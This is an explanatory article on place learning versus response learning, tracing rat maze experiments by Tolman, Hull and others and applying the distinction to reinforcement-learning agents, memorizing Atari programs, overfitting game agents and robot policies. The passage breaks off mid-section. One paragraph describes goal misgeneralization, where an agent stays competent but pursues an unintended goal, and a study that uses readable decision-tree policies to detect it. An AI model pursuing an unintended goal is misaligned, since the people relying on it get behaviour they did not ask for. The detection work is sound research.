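# Place Learning and Response Learning in Artificial Navigation and Planning Agents

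## What did the maze experiments with rats ask, and how did the dispute end?

Place learning and response learning are two ways an animal or artificial agent can learn to reach a goal reliably. In place learning, the learner finds out where the goal is, so it can get there from a new starting point or by a new route. In response learning, it learns which movement to make at a given cue or step ("turn right at the junction") without learning where that movement leads. The distinction comes from experiments on rats in mazes in the 1940s. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to neural networks that navigate, play board games and plan.

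During training, the two kinds of learning usually look the same. A rat that always starts from one spot and always finds food at another will run there quickly whether it has learned the location or the turn. Researchers can tell which it has learned only by changing the setup, such as by moving the starting point, blocking an alley, or opening a new corridor. Psychologists put much ingenuity into finding the right change, and then argued over what the rats' behavior meant.

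### Hull's habits and Tolman's maps

The American psychologists Clark Hull and Edward Tolman led the opposing camps. Hull held that animals learn associations between stimuli and responses. As Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the dispute, Hull gave each association a "habit strength", which grows whenever the response follows the stimulus and then reduces a drive such as hunger. Habit strength multiplied by drive determines how likely the animal is to respond. With enough repetition, the stimulus triggers the response automatically, even in an animal that is barely hungry. A well-practiced maze run is then a string of habits in which the sight and feel of each junction trigger a turn that brings the rat to the next. In this account, nothing in the rat represents the food's location. Hull distrusted words like "purpose" and "expectation", and he advised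 psychologists to think of the animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot".

Tolman thought that rats learn how the things around them are related, for example that a right turn leads to a particular corridor and that the corridor leads to food. In a 1948 article, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men", he wrote that "something like a field map of the environment" forms in the rat's brain. In the sense relevant to navigation, a cognitive map is an internal representation of how places are connected or arranged, which the animal uses to choose its actions. Tolman's own concept was broader and, as Grieves (2015) points out in *The Neural Basis of a Cognitive Map*, included the animal's expectations and needs as well as the layout of the maze. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that people who interpret the 1948 article in terms of later cognitive psychology badly misunderstand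 it.

The plainest case of response learning predates both theories. In 1908 Harvey Carr and John B. Watson trained rats to run a maze quickly and without errors, then shortened one of its alleys. The rats ran straight into the wall at the end. This proves only that they had stopped paying attention to what was in front of them, since a rat following an outdated map would have hit the wall too. But a stored series of movements is the simpler explanation. Engineers call this an open-loop action sequence, a fixed list of moves that an agent runs through regardless of what it observes.

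### Three tasks in a plus-shaped maze

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish designed a direct test using a maze shaped like a plus sign. Rats start from one of two opposite arms, say north or south, and food can be at the end of the east or west arm.

In the place task, the food stays in one arm of the maze, say the west, while the experimenter releases the rat sometimes from the north and sometimes from the south. The rat must turn right at the junction when it starts in the north and left when it starts in the south, so no single turn always leads to the food. In the response task, the food is in the west when the rat starts in the north and in the east when it starts in the south. A right turn therefore always leads to the food, even though the food's location changes.

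The rats learned the place task much faster. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can learn both to head for the goal and to turn right, but that heading for the goal is "simpler and more primitive."

Hugh Blodgett, who had earned his doctorate under Tolman, was not convinced. In 1948 he and McCutchan published a third version, now called the dual-solution task. The start arm and the food arm never change, so the rat can succeed by learning either the place or the turn. Blodgett and McCutchan made the room look the same in every direction except for one reflective disc, ten inches across, just outside the maze. After training, they moved the disc to the opposite side of the room for a probe trial, a test in which place learning and response learning predict different behavior. Rats that had used the disc to locate the food should have switched arms, but most rats made the same turn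 as before.

Goodman fairly objects that with this design's single landmark, even the supposed place learner may only have learned to run toward a shiny disc, which is itself a response to a stimulus. Later experimenters therefore filled the room with many objects, left them in place and changed the rat's starting point instead. Suppose a rat has learned to start in the north and turn right, into the west arm. On the probe trial it starts in the south. If it turns right again, it ends up in the east arm and counts as a response learner. If it turns left, it reaches the arm where the food used to be and counts as a place learner.

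Comparing how quickly rats learn two tasks shows which task they find easier. This version of the probe trial is a better test because it shows what rats learned when either kind of learning would have earned them the food, which is the situation most animals and most artificial agents are in.

### Learning without reward, detours and shortcuts

Some of Tolman's other evidence was more awkward for Hull than the plus-maze. The best known concerns latent learning, which happens without reward and doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze of 14 linked T-junctions. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found food only from the eleventh day. For ten days the third group did about as badly as the rats that never got food, but within a session or two of the food's arrival it did about as well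 as the rats that had always had it. Grieves describes the result as startling. The rats had apparently been learning the maze before there was any food in it.

In defense of stimulus-response theory, Meehl and MacCorquodale pointed out that errors had already fallen slightly in the unfed groups, so those rats must have acquired a weak habit of running to the end. On this account, food then raised their motivation, which multiplies habit, and performance improved sharply. But higher motivation would strengthen wrong turns as well as right ones, so the explanation works only if the unfed rats already favored the right turns. Nicholas Mackintosh later suggested that they might have done so because hitting a dead end is unpleasant and being lifted out of the maze may be a relief. Several laboratories also failed to reproduce the effect.

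A detour test blocks the animal's usual route. In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik gave rats a short, a medium and a long path to food, and the rats came to prefer them in that order. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked the short path before the shared stretch, the rats backed up and took the medium one. When they blocked the shared stretch, most rats skipped the medium path and went straight to the long one. A ranking of habits does not predict this, because it would send the rats to the medium path, their second choice, in both cases. A rat that knows the two paths meet before the food can work out that both are closed.

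A shortcut test opens a more direct route that the animal has never taken. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to cross a circular platform and follow a winding alley to food. They then blocked the alley and opened 18 new ones that radiated from the platform, which is why the apparatus is called the sunburst maze. If the rats had learned only which movements led to food, they should have picked one of the alleys closest to the old one, number 9 or 10, as Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains. A significant number instead took an alley like number 6, which pointed at the food, as they should have if they knew roughly where it was.

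The sunburst maze was perhaps the strongest argument for Tolman, since the rats had never taken the new alley or been rewarded for taking it. But there was a light near the food throughout the experiment. Tolman regarded it as a landmark that the rats used to get their bearings. His critics replied that the rats may simply have walked toward the light.

### The shortcut results have held up badly

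Later experimenters tried to remove the beacon and keep the shortcut, with mixed success. In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals*, Dudchenko and Grieves (2013) adapted a task on which young children do well. Eight rats made 110 training runs through a series of four square boxes to reach food. The experimenters then blocked the usual route and opened three new ones, one of which led directly to the food. The rats showed no preference for it. They failed again on open platforms, where they could see from one platform to the others.

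In a third experiment, new rats explored a maze without food before training. Some could walk through a future shortcut, while a transparent barrier blocked it for the others. All the rats then trained with the shortcut closed. When the experimenters blocked the trained route and opened the shortcut and two other routes, the rats that had walked through the shortcut before chose it 70% of the time, according to Grieves. The others chose it 17% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three routes.

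Dudchenko and Grieves concluded that rats cannot make a truly novel spatial inference and that "the use of a shortcut requires learning". This is evidence against the idea that a rat consults something like a floor plan. It is much weaker evidence against cognitive maps in general, because an animal can represent which places connect without representing how they lie in space. The rats that succeeded had never found food by way of the shortcut, so no reward had reinforced the habit of taking it. They seem to have remembered that a passage joined two places and used that fact once it became useful, which is another example of latent learning. They did not show that they could use distances and directions to work out a connection they had never traveled.

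Other results are mixed. Grieves cites one experiment in which rats ignored a novel shortcut in a maze with plain walls but preferred it when the walls were distinctive, and another in which rats began taking the shortcut only after a couple of trials, when it was no longer novel. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021), however, reports that Harten and colleagues tracked fruit bats from their first flight and saw them take shortcuts they could not have practiced.

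Some researchers would not accept even a clear novel shortcut as proof of a cognitive map. In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (1996), Bennett argued that no experimenter had ruled out simpler explanations of such shortcuts, such as a familiar landmark near the goal. In *Spatial inference without a cognitive map*, Bouchekioua and Blaisdell (2021) propose a model that produces both novel detours and novel shortcuts. It combines chains of learned associations with path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements. If they are right, a shortcut is evidence that an animal knows something about directions and distances, but the animal need not have combined that knowledge into one map.

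### What makes a map narrow

By the early 1950s, plus-maze experiments had produced results supporting both sides. Tolman had in a way foreseen this in the 1948 article, where he distinguished narrow "strip-maps" from broad, comprehensive ones. A rat with a strip-map knows little more than one path to the food, so it can't find the food from a new starting point, while a rat with a broad map still can. Tolman listed four conditions that he thought produce narrow maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of the trained path, and excessive motivation or frustration.

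The list has held up well. Goodman reviewed the plus-maze studies and found that rats favor place learning in rooms full of visible objects and response learning in bare, uniform ones. This largely explains why Tolman and Blodgett disagreed, since Blodgett and McCutchan's rats had only one disc to go by. Experimenters have also found that strong emotion, caused by restraint or the smell of a predator, pushes rats toward response learning. Repetition shifts rats from place to response as well. After limited training on the dual-solution task, most rats go to the place, and after extensive training most make the turn. This shift is one of the firmer findings in the literature, although in water mazes rats sometimes begin with the turn and later switch to the place, perhaps because swimming stresses them.

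In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle reviewed the evidence and concluded that the question was badly posed. He wrote that nothing in a rat's nature makes it a place learner or a response learner. It uses whatever relevant cues it has, in proportion to how much stimulation they provide and how well its senses can pick them up. The feel of its own movements may be enough in a simple maze, but it needs landmarks in a complicated one. While using landmarks, it also learns the sequence of movements, and in time it can rely on that sequence instead. Restle used ordinary stimulus-response learning to explain what Tolman had called a narrow map. He predicted that further experiments to prove that rats are by nature one kind of learner or the other would be "fruitless", and psychologists largely stopped running them.

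This seems right as an answer to the original dispute. But anyone who studies a particular animal or network still has to work out which kind of learning is in control now, given how it was trained and what it could observe.

### Both kinds of learning in one brain

In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats on the dual-solution task, four trials a day for 14 days, always from the same starting box. They ran probe trials from the opposite box on days 8 and 16, after 28 and 56 training trials. Three minutes before each probe trial, they injected either harmless saline or lidocaine, an anesthetic that briefly silences the tissue around it. The lidocaine went into either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum.

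| Injection | Probe trial on day 8 | Probe trial on day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Place | Response |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Response |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

The saline rats show the usual shift. Silencing the hippocampus on day 8 abolished place learning, and no turning habit replaced it, so that habit had not yet formed. The most important result is in the bottom right cell. By day 16 a normal rat makes the turn, but a rat with its caudate nucleus silenced goes to the place. Overtraining had not erased the place learning, even though a habit had taken control of behavior. Packard's encyclopedia entry, *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, describes the place memory as "un-masked". It also covers a follow-up in which he injected glutamate, a chemical messenger that can strengthen memory, soon after early training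 sessions. Rats given glutamate in the hippocampus still went to the place on day 16, while those given it in the caudate nucleus made the turn by day 8.

Rats can sometimes find a familiar place without a working hippocampus, so calling it the seat of the map is too simple. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023), researchers silenced the hippocampus in 28 rats that already knew a fixed home location. The rats still took efficient new paths there from random starting points. Perhaps an animal needs the hippocampus to learn a place but not to find it once it is very familiar, though this does not easily explain why other rats lost their way on day 8.

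Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, trained rats to run for chocolate pellets and gave 24 of them two probe trials from the opposite arm. Before one trial, the rats could eat their fill of ordinary food for an hour. In that trial, 14 went to the place and 10 made the turn, which is no clear preference. Before the other, they could eat their fill of the chocolate pellets, so they had little desire for the reward used in the maze. In that trial, only 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn. The maze contained no food in either trial, so the rats could not learn anything new from it. Going to the place depended on still wanting the reward, whereas the rats made the turn even when they no longer cared about it. Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between model-based choice, which takes into account what an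 action leads to, and model-free choice, which relies on stored tendencies.

### The vocabulary for networks

Machines like the robot Hull imagined now exist. What follows is mostly about artificial agents, which are programs that receive observations and select actions. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections.

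Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after its actions, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward in future. Food plays roughly the same role for the rat, except that a reward signal in a computer need not satisfy any desire.

Two kinds of network come up repeatedly. A recurrent network passes some of its activity from each time step to the next, which gives it a memory where it could in principle build a map as it moves. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a whole sequence of items, such as words or moves, and computes at each position how much weight to give the others. Researchers often train it only to predict the next item.

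Unlike with rats, researchers can record and change everything inside a network. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity, such as the agent's position, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not be using it. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they edit the internal activity and see whether the behavior changes as their hypothesis predicts. Packard and McGaugh's use of lidocaine in rats was a crude intervention of this kind.

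Conditions are out of distribution when they differ from those in which the agent trained. For a rat that has always started in the north, starting in the south is slightly out of distribution.

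## How do the two kinds of learning translate into algorithms?

Hull and Tolman argued in words, and terms such as "habit" and "map" leave much unspecified. Anyone who writes an algorithm has to specify what the learner stores and how it turns that into a movement. Others can then work out which experiments would tell one learner from another.

Reinforcement learning researchers describe an environment as a set of states, such as positions in a maze, and a set of actions that lead from one state to the next. Each state s has a reward R(s), which is usually zero. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step the learner takes to reach it. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the learner can expect from there on, so states close to food have high values.

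### Four learners in a maze with two corridors

Take a maze in which a short corridor leads from a starting junction to food in 2 steps, and a long corridor leads to the same food in 4. The reward is 1 on arrival and the discount is 0.9. The short route is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the long one 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. (Some authors start discounting one step later, which gives 0.9 and 0.729 and the same ranking.)

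The simplest learner stores an open-loop action sequence: "enter the short corridor, go forward."

Q-learning, the standard model-free algorithm, stores a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The number estimates the value of taking that action and choosing well afterward. After each step from s to a new state s′, the learner corrects the entry for what it just did:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (R(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))

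Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest number stored for any action in the new state, or 1 if the new state is the food. The learning rate α sets how much of the error to correct. Suppose α is 0.5 and every entry in the table starts at zero. The first run down the short corridor raises only the entry for the last step, to 0.45. The second run raises that entry to 0.675 and the entry for entering the corridor to about 0.20. With more runs, value spreads backward from the food until the two entries settle at 0.9 and 0.81. To act, the learner takes the action with the highest number for its current state, but the table doesn't record where that action leads.

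The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores a different table. Its entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to state s′ that the learner can expect after starting in s, with later visits discounted. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, given how the learner usually behaves, then

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I counts the current state as one visit. The learner keeps the rewards in a separate list and multiplies the two to get a value:

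V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over all states s′

The first square of the short corridor is one step from the food, so its entry for the food is 0.9. The first square of the long corridor is three steps away, so its entry is 0.729. The learner compares the entries for the squares it could step onto and picks the short corridor. It learns the entries of M by error correction similar to Q-learning's, using visits to squares instead of rewards.

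A model-based learner stores a world model, which here consists of the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to s′, along with the rewards. It calculates values from the model when it needs them:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is over actions. A program can solve this by applying the formula to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. This takes far too long in a large environment, so many programs instead search a tree of possible futures from the current state only.

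### Blocking the corridor and moving the food

Before anything changes, all four learners run down the short corridor, but the three changes in the table below distinguish them. The barrier stands at the far end of the short corridor, out of sight from the junction. When the food moves, it goes to the middle of the long corridor, and an experimenter briefly places the learner there once to show it the food. In the last column, the learner first explores the maze without food and is then shown food in the usual place in the same way.

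| Learner | Barrier in the short corridor | Food moves | Food appears after exploration without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop sequence | Walks into the barrier | Goes to the old place | Has no rewarded sequence to repeat |
| Q-learning | Goes back to the barrier before trying the long corridor | Goes to the old place | Must learn the route from scratch |
| Successor representation | Goes back to the barrier before trying the long corridor | Goes to the new place | Goes to the food |
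| Model-based search | Turns around and takes the long corridor | Goes to the new place | Goes to the food |

The Q-learner is slow to adapt to the barrier because its other entries are out of date. Turning back from the dead end has a stored value of 0.729, because it leads to a junction that used to be worth 0.81, so the dead end still has a high value. With a learning rate of 0.5, the entry for entering the short corridor falls to 0.733 on the first visit, 0.679 on the second and 0.633 on the third, when it first drops below the 0.656 of the long corridor. The successor learner also makes three visits, because its predictions about where it will end up are out of date too. The model-based learner deletes one connection and recalculates. The only route left is to go back and around, which takes five steps and is worth 0.59.

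*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the successor representation and its relatives, describes in general terms the trade-off between learning a model and storing values. When a route is blocked, a model needs to change in only one place, but a learner with stored values has to correct them through experience at every point leading to the block. In return, that learner can act without computing a plan.

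When the food moves, the successor learner changes two numbers in its reward list. The first square of the long corridor now has a value of 0.9, because the learner's predictions from there already include the square where the food now lies. The first square of the short corridor has a value of zero, because the learner's runs from there always ended at the old food place. The learner therefore heads the right way on the first try, as the model-based learner does. But M describes where the learner's old behavior led. If the food had moved into a side passage that the learner always walked past, M would contain no expected visits to it, and the learner could not use M to find the food. A model-based learner that had once seen the passage could still plan a route into it.

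The last column corresponds to Tolman and Honzik's latent learning experiment. Without reward, every entry in a Q-table stays at zero no matter how long the learner explores, but exploration still fills in M and T.

### The plus maze tests the frame of reference

In the plus maze, the same learners train from the south arm with food in the east arm. A learner that stores "turn right at the junction" finds the food in training but goes west when it starts from the north arm on the probe trial, as a response learner should.

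A Q-learner can be given the maze as a grid, with positions as states and compass directions as actions. After training, the highest entry in its table for the center is "go east." If it then starts in the north arm, where it has never been, it has no useful entries there, but it eventually reaches the center because the arm leads nowhere else. At the center it looks up the same entry, goes east and passes the probe trial. An experimenter would count it as a place learner, though it has only stored which movement to make at one spot. It has no record of where the food is or how the arms connect. If a barrier closed the east arm and a new passage led around it, the Q-learner would have to find the passage by trial and error.

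Conversely, a learner might have a good world model whose states are views and whose actions are left and right turns. If the junction looked the same from both sides, the model would predict that a right turn leads to food, and the learner would plan its way into the wrong arm.

The plus maze tests whether a learner uses directions relative to its body or directions fixed to the room. Passing this test takes some skill for a rat, which has to work out its position and heading from what it sees and feels, but none for a program that receives its coordinates as input. To test for a map, an experimenter needs to block routes, move or devalue rewards, or let the learner explore before any reward is available. The experiment in which rats ate their fill of chocolate pellets before the probe trial tested for a map by devaluing the reward.

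Rats do well on at least one demanding test with a moved goal, a water maze in which they swim through cloudy water to find a hidden platform. *Reinforcement learning approaches to hippocampus-dependent flexible spatial navigation* (Tessereau, O'Dea and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the platform moves every day and the rat gets four trials at each new location. Most of the improvement comes between the first trial and the second. If the experimenters remove the platform on the second trial, the rat searches mainly around the spot where it found the platform on the first. The review compares the rats with an actor-critic learner, a model-free design in which one component estimates the value of the current location and another chooses the direction. That learner can match the rats' one-trial learning only with an added map-like representation of location, which lets it head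 straight for remembered coordinates.

A map helps an agent only under some conditions. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (2026), Madani, Burns and colleagues simulated an agent that walks from home to food every day across a grid where some of the barriers move overnight. The agent sees only the neighboring squares and estimates its position by path integration, which becomes inaccurate when a step misfires. Agents that remembered barriers and planned around them sometimes needed less than a twentieth of the steps that simpler agents took, and their advantage grew with the distance and the number of barriers. But this advantage depended on the barriers not moving too often and the position estimates not being too far off. Agents that only planned could do very badly, because planning doesn't help until the agent has found the food.

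### Rats, people and algorithms in the same maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, ran a direct comparison. Their maze was a square of 10 by 10 removable platforms, with a hidden goal that stayed in the same position relative to a black curtain on one side. Nine rats ran the physical maze for chocolate milk. Eighteen people walked through a virtual copy for money, with fog on the floor so that they could see only the adjacent platforms. After training on the full square, they all faced the same sequence of 25 layouts, in which missing platforms left gaps that they had to go around. They had ten trials of up to 45 seconds on each layout, every time from a different starting point.

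The researchers put a Q-learner, a successor learner and a model-based learner through the same sequence. The model-based learner kept a record of which platforms were present and always planned the shortest route that its record allowed. The researchers then checked which algorithm gave the highest probability to the moves that each rat and person made. The successor learner did so in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the Q-learner fit worst in both species.

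In the team's simulations, Q-learners tended to stay near a gap on their old route, and they did worse as the ten trials went on because the later starting points required longer detours. The model-based learner reached the goal most often. It did better than the rats throughout, and better than people on the first five trials of a layout. Its success rate was also the closest to that of people, but judging by success rates alone would have led to the wrong algorithm for them. People's routes looked most like the model-based learner's on the first few trials of a new layout, and later looked more like the successor learner's. de Cothi and colleagues suggest that planning is demanding and that people switch to stored predictions once these work well enough.

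If that is right, rats and people both have a map in these conditions, in that they represent how places connect, but it is biased toward the routes they usually take, rather like Tolman's strip-map. The evidence for the exact algorithm is weaker. The study compared only three candidates, and its planner was flawless. A planner that looked only a few steps ahead might have fit better. The algorithms also received their exact position on the grid, which the rats and people had to work out from the curtain, so the study can't show how an animal acquires such a map.

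### Habits that look like planning

Psychologists wanted a test that would separate model-free from model-based choice over hundreds of trials without rebuilding a maze. The most popular such test is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes a version in which a person first chooses Left or Right. Left usually leads to a green screen and Right to a yellow one, but sometimes the reverse happens. On the colored screen, the person makes another choice, which may be rewarded. In the original design, the usual transition happens 70% of the time, and the chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

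Suppose a person chooses Left, reaches the yellow screen by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose Left again because that action was followed by a win. A model-based learner raises its estimate of the yellow screen's value and switches to Right, which usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure how often people repeat their first choice after each combination of transition and outcome. A person looks model-free if winning has the same effect on repetition after common and rare transitions, and model-based if the effect reverses after rare ones.

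People tend to show a mixture, which researchers describe with a weight w between 0 and 1:

Q(a) = w × Q(a) from the model + (1 − w) × Q(a) from stored values

Researchers still use the formula routinely. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) includes it among the baselines that new theories must beat.

The original task has a weakness: planning earns almost no extra reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds of learner at their best settings. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the model-based one on 55.7%. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning. This hardly matters for people who have been told the rules and are willing to follow them, but an animal is unlikely to plan without some benefit.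 Akam and colleagues therefore tried a simpler task with more extreme probabilities. The usual transition happened 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the model-based learner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%.

Making planning worthwhile also made it easier to fake. Akam and colleagues built two learners that never predict where an action leads but still show the model-based pattern. One uses the last reward as a cue. It treats the four possible outcomes of the previous trial as four different situations and learns a fixed response to each:

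- After a win on green, choose Left.
- After a win on yellow, choose Right.
- After a loss on green, choose Right.
- After a loss on yellow, choose Left.

An agent with this kind of stimulus-response habit, in Hull's sense, switches to Right after a rare transition to yellow and a win, just as a planner would. Researchers can distinguish the two by examining earlier trials, because the habitual agent's choices depend only on the most recent trial, while a planner's depend on several.

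The other learner is harder to distinguish from the planner. It keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently good, based on all its recent wins and losses, and follows a fixed rule of choosing Left if green is good and Right if yellow is. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state strategy, because the learner infers a condition it can't observe directly. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices showed the same pattern over many trials. Detailed statistical fits could still distinguish the two, but this was in simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, while people in these experiments typically do about 200.

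People in the two-step task probably do plan, at least at first. Most have been told how the task works and do too few trials to discover the regularity that a latent-state habit depends on. Their choices become less model-based when a second task occupies working memory, which suggests that they are planning with effort. After much more practice, the second task no longer has this effect, and Akam and colleagues suggest that a latent-state habit may have replaced the planning. This resembles the shift in overtrained rats, except that here the habit produces choices that look like planning.

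*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, still assumes that solving the two-step task requires an internal representation of the task's transitions. The latent-state learner is a counterexample. It solves the task about as well as a planner does, but it represents the transitions only as a fixed rule about which button goes with which screen.

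As a remedy, Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions from time to time, so that Left starts leading mostly to yellow. Like blocking a corridor, the reversal changes where actions lead. The rule "Left if green is good" then fails, while a planner only has to update its model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a task built this way for this reason.

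### A model-free algorithm can train a learner that looks model-based

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and others at the AI company DeepMind (2018) used a model-free algorithm to train a small recurrent network on a two-step task. The network had 48 memory units and received the current state, its last action and its last reward. Each first-stage action led to its usual second-stage state 80% of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each.

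The researchers then froze the network's connections and ran 300 more episodes. The network still adapted whenever the good state changed, using only its activity, which carried information forward from earlier trials. Slow learning in the connections had produced a network that could learn quickly through its activity, an effect called meta-reinforcement learning. This faster learning looked model-based, because the network tended to switch choices after a reward that followed a rare transition, and its choices reflected several past trials the way a planner's would.

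The pattern does not establish that the network was planning. *Learning to reinforcement learn*, a 2016 report on an earlier version, noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state can produce the same pattern, and added, "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates." In 2018, Wang and colleagues added the analysis of earlier trials and reported that the pattern ruled out an alternative model-free mechanism. But that analysis detects a learner that uses the last reward as a cue, not a latent-state learner. The transitions also stayed the same in every episode, so the network never needed to represent them separately from the rule about what to choose.

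Wang and colleagues also compared the network's prediction errors, the gaps between the reward it expected and the reward it got, with those of a model-based algorithm, and found a close match (r² = 0.89). However, that algorithm worked by estimating which second-stage state was currently the good one, which a latent-state learner also does. The match is therefore good evidence that the network tracked which state was good, but much weaker evidence that it looked ahead.

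Knowing the training method therefore isn't enough to know what a network has learned. "Model-free" describes how the algorithm adjusts the connections, and the finished network may contain a table of habits, a latent-state rule or a real planner. *Learning to reinforcement learn* suggests that more varied training tasks make planning more likely, and researchers have since found planning inside networks trained model-free on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Fixed habits can be enough when only a few things change. They become less useful as the number of possible mazes grows, because the network would need a separate response for each one.

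## When does an artificial agent learn only a series of moves?

An agent can earn full reward with a stored series of moves as long as nothing in its surroundings varies. Researchers have built a few agents like this on purpose and have trained many more by accident. They usually call the result memorization, but that word covers three different things:

- An open-loop sequence runs the same way whatever the agent observes.
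- A cue-tied reaction depends on what the agent observes, but only to select a stored movement, as when a certain view sets off a certain reach of the arm.
- An overfitted policy works in its training layouts and fails in others. Within the familiar layouts it may do anything from replaying moves to planning with an accurate map.

An agent has learned only responses if it runs an open-loop sequence of actions or ties each action to a cue. An agent that overfits to one maze is not necessarily a response learner, since a rat that knows one maze thoroughly also gets lost in a new one.

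### A program that replays its best game

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of dozens of Atari 2600 games, became a standard test for reinforcement learning in the 2010s. The original version had almost no randomness. Each game began in the same state, and the same joystick moves always had the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) showed how well a program could do by exploiting this. Their program, the Brute, keeps a branching record of every game it has played. It replays the best series of moves it has found so far and occasionally tries a random move to look for a better one.

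They compared it with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on five games. They then repeated the comparison with "sticky actions", where at each step the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

| Game | Brute | Brute with sticky actions | DQN | DQN with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
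| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on two of the games. Under a different scoring procedure, it had earlier beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The Brute does very poorly with sticky actions because a long plan almost never runs as intended. If each of 20 moves differs from the one before, the chance that the game carries out all of them on time is 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%. DQN's scores hardly drop because it chooses each action based on the current screen.

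Other researchers had tried to discourage memorization by varying only the start of the game, for example by making the agent wait for a random number of steps. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well, because everything after the start remains predictable and the program can store a separate sequence of moves for each start. The plus-maze probe trial has a similar limitation, since a new starting point exposes a response learner only if it has never trained from there. Sticky actions soon became common practice, and *Dopamine* (2018), a widely used software package for reinforcement learning, turned them on by default.

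The Brute learns more than a list of moves. It records what followed each action and works backward through the record to value its options, much as a model-based learner does. But it treats every history as a separate state, so nothing it learns after one series of moves helps it after another that leads to the same position. A map would represent that position as a single state, whichever series of moves led there.

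### Agents that know only their training levels

An agent that performs well with sticky actions must be responding to what it sees, but it may still do badly in a new layout. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well agents handle new layouts using CoinRun, a game that can generate any number of levels, in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and some gap remained even at 16,000.

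That is a lot of levels to overfit to, and it is hard to believe that the agents stored a series of moves for each. Test scores alone can't show what they did store. In 2018, Vikas Dhiman and colleagues tested a recurrent agent more directly, varying the starting point, the goal and the 3D maze separately. In mazes from its training, the agent gathered information about the layout and used it to reach the goal. It still did so when the goal moved within the same maze, though its routes were far from the best ones. In mazes it had never seen, it failed to gather and use such information. The agent had overfitted to its training mazes, but within them it had learned more than a series of moves.

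A readable policy makes it easier to tell what an agent has learned. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trains policies as decision trees, series of if-then tests that a person can follow from observation to action. One case study is about detecting goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. It uses DistShift, a small grid where the agent must cross from one corner to another without stepping in lava. If the goal and the lava never move in training, a tree can earn full reward without testing where either of them is. A reader can check the tree for such tests before moving the goal or the lava. Marton also retrained the trees on randomized layouts, where a fixed route is useless.

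### Robots that reach for where the bottle used to be

Some striking recent cases come from robot arms. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Researchers usually train it to imitate human demonstrations and often test it on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. The best models succeed on well over 90% of attempts, but the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference.

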